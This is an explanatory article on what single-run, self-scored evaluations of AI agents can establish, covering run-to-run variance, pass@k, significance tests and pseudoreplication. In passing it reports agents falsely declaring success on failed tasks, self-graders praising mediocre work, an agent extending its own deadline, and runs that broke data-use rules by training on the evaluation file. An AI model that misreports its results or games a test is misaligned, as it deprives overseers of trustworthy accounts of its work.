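# Single-run AI evaluations scored by the models themselves: what their results can and cannot establish

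## What is a single-run, self-scored evaluation?

In a single-run, self-scored evaluation, researchers test an AI model once for each setting they compare, and the model scores its own performance. Researchers often use this format for long, open-ended tasks, such as running a business, living among other models in a simulated town or spending half a day on a research project. The models usually work as agents, using tools over many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones.

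A run is one complete execution of an evaluation, from starting state to final score. A condition is one setting in the comparison, usually one model with fixed prompts and tools. If four models each play the same simulation once, the test has four conditions and one run per condition. A judge is a language model that scores or classifies a model's output. Ground truth is a record or test that settles whether a score is right without relying on a model's judgment, such as a ledger, a log or a unit test (a small program that checks whether a piece of code works). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that may end a conversation with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

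In a single-run, self-scored evaluation in its full form, researchers run each condition once, don't commit to hypotheses or methods in advance, and don't test for significance. The model produces its own scores, and nobody independent classifies the results. A study can have only some of these features.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol a set of instructions and had it choose a research question, carry out the study and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent revised it. Five runs under one setting produced five papers, on subjects such as tree-cover change and the mapping of small wetlands. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each graded every finished paper twice. On a ten-point scale, Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse's averaged 4.1. For one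 paper, Gemini recommended minor revision both times, while Muse recommended major revision once and rejection once. No human graded the papers, so the study cannot show which model's grades were more accurate.

Fujimura had safeguards that a fully single-run, self-scored evaluation lacks. The judges came from different model families than the research agent. Four of the five runs followed a plan that Fujimura had registered beforehand. The fifth was a pilot, which Fujimura added to the count through a disclosed amendment after three of the later results were known. The development phase was closer to a single-run, self-scored evaluation. Fujimura tried 13 earlier setups, no two with the same model and the same instructions, and ran each once. For one of them, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science from the instructions and added a sentence suggesting societal problems. The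 agent then wrote 14 of its 15 candidate questions about such problems, compared with none in the previous run. Fujimura calls these results observations rather than controlled comparisons because other parts of the instructions changed at the same time.

### What the missing safeguards protect against

Repeated runs protect against mistaking luck for a property of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can grow over a long task, so the same model gets different scores under the same condition. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had models direct two simulated workers who bought parts and assembled desk lamps. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each version of the task three times. When it worked without a hint sheet, differences among those repeats accounted for 88% of the variance in the number of lamps it delivered.

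Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone collects the data. It helps protect against researchers adjusting the prompt, model or metric until their preferred answer appears, which they may do without meaning to mislead. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses a strict version of preregistration. The researchers fixed their protocol on March 25, 2026 and committed to testing it on models that no company had yet released, so they could not have tuned it to those models' answers.

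In independent coding, people or systems classify material they did not produce, without knowing the hypothesis or seeing each other's labels. This protects against categories that only one reader would find in the data. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a person writes the list of categories from a sample of transcripts, models from several vendors apply it to all the transcripts, and a person working blind checks each category on transcripts that were held back. In one of its studies, agreement on most categories was between 0.80 and 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it was 0.54 for self-citation. The human check revealed that the self-citation counts were less reliable than the others.

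A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, which protects against mistaking noise for a ranking. Even with a fair number of runs, a difference may not pass the test. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents answer questions from a company's business systems, each agent had 24 runs, but the 95% confidence intervals were still up to 37 percentage points wide and most of the differences between agents had no statistical support.

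The remaining safeguard is to have something other than the model score the work, preferably by checking it against ground truth. Otherwise, the score may reflect what the model tends to say about its work rather than what it did.

Repeated runs and outside scoring do not substitute for one another. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies with language models, forecasts aggregate indices using only single runs, but scores the forecasts against several years of official statistics. The forecast errors are therefore real, though it is unclear how much they would change on a second run. Repeating a self-scored test makes the average score more precise, but it is still an average of the model's own ratings, with no outside check.

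### Three kinds of self-generated metric

A self-generated metric is any score that the evaluated model produces. The simplest kind is a grade for its own work. An engineer at Anthropic who had Claude design web pages and build applications found that agents confidently praised their own output even when a person would have called it mediocre. The problem was worst for design, which has no pass-or-fail test. Using a separate agent to grade the work helped, although that agent also tended to grade generously until the engineer had tuned it over several rounds.

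A separate instance of a model still counts as the same model here. In the lamp-building task of Ahmed and Khalil, GPT-6.1 Sol is the main agent under test, a second instance of Sol simulates the workers and the shops, and another decides how many lamps qualify. Using a judge from a different model family avoids self-grading in this strict sense, but the judge can still share preferences with the model it grades. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tested several models as scorers of creative writing. The scorers disagreed about the rankings and systematically favoured text written by language models, so the study relied on human raters who did not know the source of each text.

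A model can also report its own confidence, success or traits. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such reports with ground truth. In AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, an agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, and unit tests separately check whether it did the task. Among 1,879 failed attempts in which the agent had declared a result, it had declared success in 1,425 (75.8%). Those agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure covers only failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current model's reports are wrong. It does show how inaccurate a success rate could be if the agents' own declarations were the only data. Agents can also get details such as times wrong. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent misread an old message as new and extended its own deadline by up to 260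 seconds, and Fujimura took all times from the management records instead.

The third kind is harder to notice because it looks like observation. Models in a simulation assign labels as part of the action, and researchers later count those labels as data. For example, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) turned the relationships that simulated townspeople declared, such as "collaborator" or "rival", into a score called Bonds. A log can prove that one agent called another a collaborator, but establishing whether they ever collaborated requires a record of what they did together.

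### Four claims, and two uses for a result

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading AI safety evaluations as biologists read papers, by asking what the experiment measured and which claims the measurement supports. Her example is the Western blot, a laboratory test that shows how much of a protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of the protein, a paper may conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the blot measures only the amount of protein, and the cells might instead be breaking it down faster.

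Readers of an AI evaluation can likewise confuse four claims: that something can happen, how often it happens, that one model differs from another, and why. Fujimura's five runs do not support all four equally.

| Claim | What the five runs offer |
|---|---|
| An agent can go from its own question to a finished paper without research advice | Direct support. The logs record no such advice, and a reviewer reran every first draft and reproduced its numbers |
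| How often an agent manages this | Five completions in five attempts, which fit any true rate from about 48% to 100% at 95% confidence |
| One model is better at it than another | Nothing, since a single model did all the research |
| The question-finding procedure, the critique or the review explains the outcome | Nothing, since no run left one of them out |

The 48% comes from a standard calculation that assumes the runs are independent. If the true completion rate is *p*, the probability of five successes in a row is *p*⁵, which is 2.5% when *p* is about 0.48. The separate claim that the papers are good is supported only by the AI judges' assessments.

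A lead is a result that gives a reason to investigate a claim but doesn't measure the size or frequency of the claimed effect. An estimate is a figure for a rate, a difference or an effect, with a defensible statement of its uncertainty. Whether a number is a lead or an estimate depends on the evidence supporting it and has little to do with its precision. For example, "14 of 15 candidate questions" is exact, but it is only a lead when used as evidence for the power of one added sentence. Some researchers make this distinction themselves. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents competing or cooperating to survive, ran each setting from five random starting points and presents its results in the limitations section as "evidence of possible dynamics".

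Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes a group of agents, built on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that spent two weeks on an experiment with human subjects. The agents recruited 39 participants but forgot to include the experimental condition. This one occurrence shows that agents can fail this way, which gives anyone who plans to have them run a study a reason to check the design. It is not enough to estimate whether they would forget in one attempt out of two or one out of fifty.

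The work of Ahmed and Khalil contains both a lead and an estimate. They began with a single real attempt, in which GPT-6.1 Sol directed two human workers in Cairo for five shifts and ended with two lamps. Sol had bought one of the five stands in a shop and never obtained the rest. This attempt provided the lead, which was that the model may fail at such work because it does not know where to buy parts and how to organise the job. Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation from the transcripts and ran Sol on five versions of it, with and without a page of advice on those points, in three rounds. The advice added an average of 8.5 lamps per run (95% interval 6.9 to 10.1). This is an estimate for the simulated city only, and Ahmed and Khalil write that they have no evidence that scores there predict performance with real workers.

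### Why such evaluations are common

Long agent runs are expensive. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a standardised comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts at tasks across nine models and nine benchmarks, with one pass through each combination. Eight passes would cost roughly $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which says most current spending on evaluation buys single-run measurements. Time is also a limit. Sol takes 4 to 10 hours to run the lamp task once, and *SocioVerse2* says that repeating its multi-year forecasts would exceed a typical research budget.

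However, cost explains less than it may seem to, because short tests are cheap. Putting one model through any of the studies in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* costs a few dollars or less. A preregistration needs a dated document but no computing power.

The pace of model releases also puts pressure on testers. Some outside testers now get days with a new model before its release, where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Many also share one access point with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. These teams have to choose between running a long test once and running a short test many times, and the long test may be the only one that elicits the behaviour they want to study.

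Self-scoring arises for a different reason. Much of what people want to know about agents has no agreed answer key. Anthropic notes that research tasks such as a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards, and that experts may disagree about whether either is complete. Human graders are the most trusted option for such tasks, but they are slow and expensive, while a model can grade any number of transcripts on request. Fujimura published with AI reviews alone and left a human evaluation of the five papers for later.

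## How much does a score change when nothing but the run changes?

The simplest way to find out is to give the same agent the same tasks many times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent tries to resolve a reported issue in a real code repository, and unit tests check the result.

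The study covered three models: Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its instructions, carry out its commands and return the results. Each pairing of model and scaffold was run at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. This made 12 conditions, each with ten runs of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, commands and results in one attempt at a task.

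Within a condition, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, which measures how far a run typically falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, averaged 23.9%, but single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Researchers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one run, and chance alone can produce a difference of that size. Chance can't produce the largest differences in the data, such as the one between Devstral-2's average of 63.5% in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and its 34.9% in R2E-Gym. One run in each scaffold would have been enough to see that gap.

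SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of capability. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. This doesn't affect the finding about variance, because the problems and the tests were the same in all ten runs. However, the three models are weaker than the best current ones, and a stronger model's scores might vary by a different amount.

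### What one score hides

The usual score on such a benchmark is pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over all tasks. Most researchers estimate it from one attempt per task. Two other measures need repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed.

Suppose an agent attempts a task *m* times and succeeds *c* times. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for that task are:

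- pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

If an agent solves a task in five runs out of ten, its pass@1 for that task is 0.5. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, one contains only failures and one contains only successes. Pass@5 is therefore 251/252, or 0.996, and pass^5 is 1/252, or 0.004. The benchmark score for each measure is its average over tasks.

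DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between the last two figures means that, over five attempts, the agent would solve about 37% of the tasks at least once and also fail them at least once. A score of 34.4% gives no hint of this, because very different agents could earn it:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
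| Hypothetical agent that always solves the same tasks and never solves the others | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Hypothetical agent with the same chance of success on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

Pass@5 is the better guide if people can check the agent's work and try again, while pass^5 is better if the agent has to work every time. Stronger agents can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5% but a pass^5 of only 49.1%.

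### Why identical runs come apart

The first cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that has a 64% chance of looking up the order next, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking for clarification and a 2% chance of denying the request. The agent therefore does something other than look up the order in more than a third of runs. Halving the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is, raises the chance of a lookup to 87%.

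The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting. The standard deviation was higher than at the model's usual temperature for four of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and unchanged for the other two. The increases may be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Temperature 0 can also change what a test measures. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored 31.4% at its usual temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0.

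The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one ranks highest. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of this nondeterminism.

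Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the result, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this reduced throughput by about 61.5% at first, and the SGLang team later brought the reduction down to about 34%. Testers who use a commercial model through its developer's servers usually can't make such changes. Even where they can, a repeatable run is only one of the runs that might have happened. Bjarnason and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing a prompt's spacing or punctuation, but not its meaning, shifted scores substantially.

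The agent's surroundings can also change its score. A web page may change between runs, a search may return different results, or a command may time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not keep a web page or a database the same.

Any of these causes can make two runs diverge by changing a single token. The model chooses each token based on everything written so far, so one difference alters the probabilities of all later tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, both very early in an attempt.

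In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a component of Django, a widely used web framework. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it wrote in one run that it would search for the component, and in the other that it would check the source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, and ended with the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the two outcomes back to the difference in wording. The runs certainly diverged there, but they also differed in many later choices, and measuring how much the first one mattered would require repeated runs from each branch.

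### Many attempts at one task

An average over 500 tasks hides most of the variation in each one. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting and personnel systems. Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps, and the agent earns points for each part it completes. On one task, handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0%, 21.4% and 67.9% of the points in three attempts, although the researchers reset the applications to the same state before each attempt. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 10%, 10% and 70%, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro earned 10% every time.

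Shi and colleagues picked these tasks as case studies, so they show how far scores can swing, but typical swings may be much smaller. The average effect is smaller but still large. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the overall score by roughly 8 points over a single attempt.

Shi and colleagues explain the swings by path dependence. An agent has to choose which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous field, or whether to retry a failed step, and a bad choice can use up 50 steps and leave too few to finish the job. Mistakes also persist in the applications. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 registered a client as a person instead of a company. The invoices, the payment and the balance all depended on that record, so the agent lost 10 of the 33 available points through one error. Longer tasks offer more chances for such errors, so scores on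 them should vary more. This is plausible, but Shi and colleagues support it only with individual cases, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work.

Three attempts are too few to show how the scores on one task are distributed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on the same task, improving a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

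In their main study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agent programs with two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. When runs that broke the task's rules were left out, the six pairings' average scores lay within 0.0095 of each other. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so runs of the same pairing typically differed more than the averages did. Scoring added almost nothing to this variation, because rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, drawing three runs from each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

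How much run-to-run variation matters depends on the question. Across about 150 runs of each model, the larger of two models from the same family scored 0.0091 higher on average, a clear gain. A tester who ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. But every run in the main study that followed the rules beat the original program, so one such run would have been enough to show that these agents could improve it.

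Publishing only the best run would have been worse than publishing a random one. Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke the data-use rules, for instance by training on the evaluation file, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695.

All these figures come from one job, and their size depends on the data. On flights from the following year, the standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairings to 0.0021, so identical runs still differed more than the pairings did.

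### Which scores are stable

Some scores barely change between runs. In *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of six language models for Arabic ran each model three times on a large set of benchmarks, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks. The least stable, a 100-question test of reasoning over long documents, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. On ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 exam questions, the average was 0.2 points or less.

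These results fit with those from SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and a model solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score from run to run is then

√(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *N*

More tasks make the score steadier, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. A task that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the variance, while one that it solves half the time adds the most. For a given average score, the standard deviation is highest when the model is equally likely to solve every task. For DeepSWE-preview, which scored 34.4% on 500 tasks, the calculated maximum is 2.1 points, and the measured standard deviation was 1.5. For the Jais 3 model with 3.7 billion parameters, the maximum is 4.7 points on the 100 long-document questions, where the measured value was 3.6, and 0.3 on ArabicMMLU, where it was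 0.2. The Jais 3 scores are therefore stable mainly because the developers averaged over many short questions. Their variance table contains no agent tasks, so it can't show whether long runs are stable.

Agents' scores can also be steady if most tasks have the same result in every run. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model averaged 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, well below the ceiling of 4.1.

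| Evaluation | Source | Tasks or questions per score | Standard deviation between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, Jais 3 model with 3.7 billion parameters | *Jais 3* | More than 14,000 | 0.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 conditions | Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| Long documents, same Jais 3 model | *Jais 3* | 100 | 3.6 points |
| Computer use, GPT-6 Astra | Aggarwal and colleagues | 50 | 1.8 points |
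| Staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shi and colleagues | 1 | About 35 points, from three attempts |

A ranking can stay the same even when scores vary between runs, if the agents' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, compares eight agents over three rounds. Their overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. Only agents with similar scores changed places.

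A benchmark's total score can stay nearly the same from run to run while the results on individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1, with an average score of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.9. Yet of the 32 cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to be inconsistent, so half may be an unusually high share. Still, anyone who used just one of these runs to judge which cases the agent can and can't pass would have been wrong about some of them.

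In a small test, an unusual score on one task can decide the comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one configuration of an agent led another by 0.054. The lead came from one task on which the other configuration had scored unusually low, and it disappeared when the author ran each configuration three more times.

Long simulations are at the unstable end of this range. When a model runs a business or a town for simulated weeks, the final figure comes from one trajectory in which early choices affect everything that follows, and there are no other tasks to offset a bad start. Repeated runs of Ahmed and Khalil's lamp-building simulation showed this instability. Some outcomes of a simulation may be much steadier, but a tester who runs it only once can't tell which ones.

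## When can a single run support a significance test?

A significance test needs several independent observations, and a single run may or may not contain them. If an agent attempts 500 separate tasks once each and the tester resets everything between tasks, the run provides 500 observations, because a failure on one task can't affect the next. If a model manages a simulated town for a month, the run may contain thousands of actions, but the earlier actions shape the later ones, so the whole run is one observation of how the model tends to manage towns.

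### One run over many tasks

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have used. The score then varies for two reasons. Other questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another attempt. For one attempt at each of *N* tasks, with *pᵢ* again the chance of solving task *i*, the two parts add up:

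variance of the score = [variance of *pᵢ* across tasks + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / *N*

For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For pass-or-fail results, the two parts in the brackets sum to the average score times one minus the average score, here 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. The measured spread between its runs implies that the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) is about 0.11, which leaves 0.12 for differences between tasks.

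| Source of variation | Variance of one attempt | Standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the same tasks again | 0.11 | 1.5 points |
| Using different tasks of the same kind | 0.12 | 1.5 points |
| Both | 0.23 | 2.1 points |

A tester with one run couldn't fill in the first two rows, because a single failure doesn't show whether the task was hard or the agent was unlucky. But they could calculate the last row from just the average score and the number of tasks. One run over many tasks can therefore have a valid error bar, unlike one run of a simulated town.

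The right row depends on whether the question is about these particular tasks or a wider range of work. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares a fixed set of tasks to a driving theory test with published questions, where only the answers to those questions matter. In that case, the error bar needs to cover only the variation between attempts. Most benchmarks stand for a wider range of work, so their error bars should also cover the variation between tasks.

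Repeated attempts reduce only the first part. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Two attempts at each question then cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. For DeepSWE-preview, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard deviation from 2.1 points to 1.5, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

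### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose two people each run DeepSWE-preview once on the same 500 tasks with the same settings. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points. About one time in twenty, the scores will differ by more than 4 points by chance.

An analyst who compares two agents using only their overall scores has to allow for even more chance variation. If the analyst treats the scores as independent samples, each with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so only a gap of at least about 5.9 points would be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is too strict when both agents attempted the same tasks, because an unusually easy set would have raised both scores.

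A paired test compares the agents task by task, so shared difficulty cancels out. If the two agents were equally likely to succeed on each task, only the variation between attempts would remain, and the threshold would fall from 5.9 points to about 4. If they had different strengths, the threshold would fall by less. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is close to the best case.

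For pass-or-fail results, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved. If the agents are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that solved each of those tasks. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the agents were equally good.

Suppose agent A solves 172 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 187, a gap of 3 percentage points. If A alone solved 48 tasks and B alone solved 63, the p-value is about 0.18, and the gap could easily be luck. If A alone solved 5 and B alone solved 20, the same gap has a p-value of 0.004. Readers who have only the overall scores can't tell these cases apart, so testers need to publish the result of every task.

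Combining pairing with repetition lets a test detect smaller differences between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Published rankings often lack this precision. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such tests, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

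Even a good paired test can't account for something that affects every task in a run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems and found significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. A test at the 5% significance level should find them in about 5%. Wang suggests that training may cause such shared effects, because the random seed used in training can affect a model's answers to all the questions. One run can therefore show that one trained model beats another, but showing that the method behind it is better would require training several models with each method.

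### Small test sets

The thresholds above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is too poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many demanding tests are that small, including MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions.

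Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results for models whose true success rates they had set, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per test. They checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed answers, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

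The errors are easiest to see near the ends of the scale. If a model answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed success rate *p̂* and *z* = 1.96 is

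[*p̂* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

The interval for the success rate is 84% to 100% for a perfect score on 20 questions and 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers. The Bayesian version starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. Its lower limit for the perfect score is also 84%.

Miller recommends the standard formula, but the two positions conflict only for small tests. For DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard interval is 30.2% to 38.6% and the Wilson interval is 30.4% to 38.7%. The Wilson interval takes no extra effort and also works on small tests, so there is little reason not to use it, though it still assumes that the results are independent.

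### Tasks that come in groups

Questions in the same test may not be independent. DROP, a reading test, has more than 9,000 questions about fewer than 600 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The usual 95% interval was about as wide with 10 templates as with 100, so with 10 it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

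Analysts can often correct for grouping by resampling whole groups instead of single questions, but this requires several groups. When Qiu also drew sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a single code repository, intervals from resampling repositories never contained the agent's score on the full benchmark, because there was only one repository to resample. A long simulation has the same problem, since all its actions belong to one group.

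### One run of one simulated world

Pseudoreplication means counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of a million. The packets all crossed the same network under the same conditions, so the student has observed one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average delay, and comparing those numbers across runs.

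Treating repeated measurements as independent can greatly exaggerate statistical significance. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of testing whether a population of rats averages 50 on some measure, using two rats measured ten times each. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027 and a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2. Treating the two rats as the sample gives a p-value of 0.287 and an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. With only one rat, the second analysis could not produce an interval.

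Researchers who know the principle may still not apply it. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed published experiments in which scientists treated parent animals and measured the offspring. In 46% of these experiments, the scientists counted dependent observations as independent, and in only 22% had they clearly replicated the right unit.

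The effective sample size expresses how much information dependent observations contain. If *n* observations from one run have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent observations. Suppose a simulated town produces 8,000 actions with a correlation of just 0.01. The effective sample size is 8,000 / 80.99, or about 99. If half of the actions are cooperative, the calculation that treats them as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, while the correct figure is 5 points. Running the town for longer would barely help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit would be 10.

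A tester can't use a single run to estimate the *r* in this calculation, because *r* depends on how much runs differ from one another. The actions in one run may look consistent only because the same chance event early on influenced them all. The tester can still report that cooperation fell in the second week of that run, but can't tell from that run alone whether it would usually fall.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) describes an experiment with populations of eight copies of one model. The copies read one of two briefings about a budget, and some populations then discussed it for 30 rounds. Before and after this, the copies answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted more in the populations that had talked than in those that had only read the briefings.

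Across the four main groups of runs, the estimated correlation between copies ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. With a correlation of 0.13, eight copies provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. Counting each copy separately would not have exaggerated the evidence at −0.08. Dependence is therefore a modest problem for some averages over eight agents, but a correlation too small to notice among eight agents can account for most of the uncertainty when there are thousands of actions.

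### The smallest p-value that a few runs can produce

When each run counts as one observation, the number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose two models each run a simulated business *m* times. If the models are equally good, their labels are interchangeable, so every way of dividing the 2*m* results into two groups of *m* is equally likely. A permutation test calculates the share of these divisions that favour the first model at least as much as the real one does.

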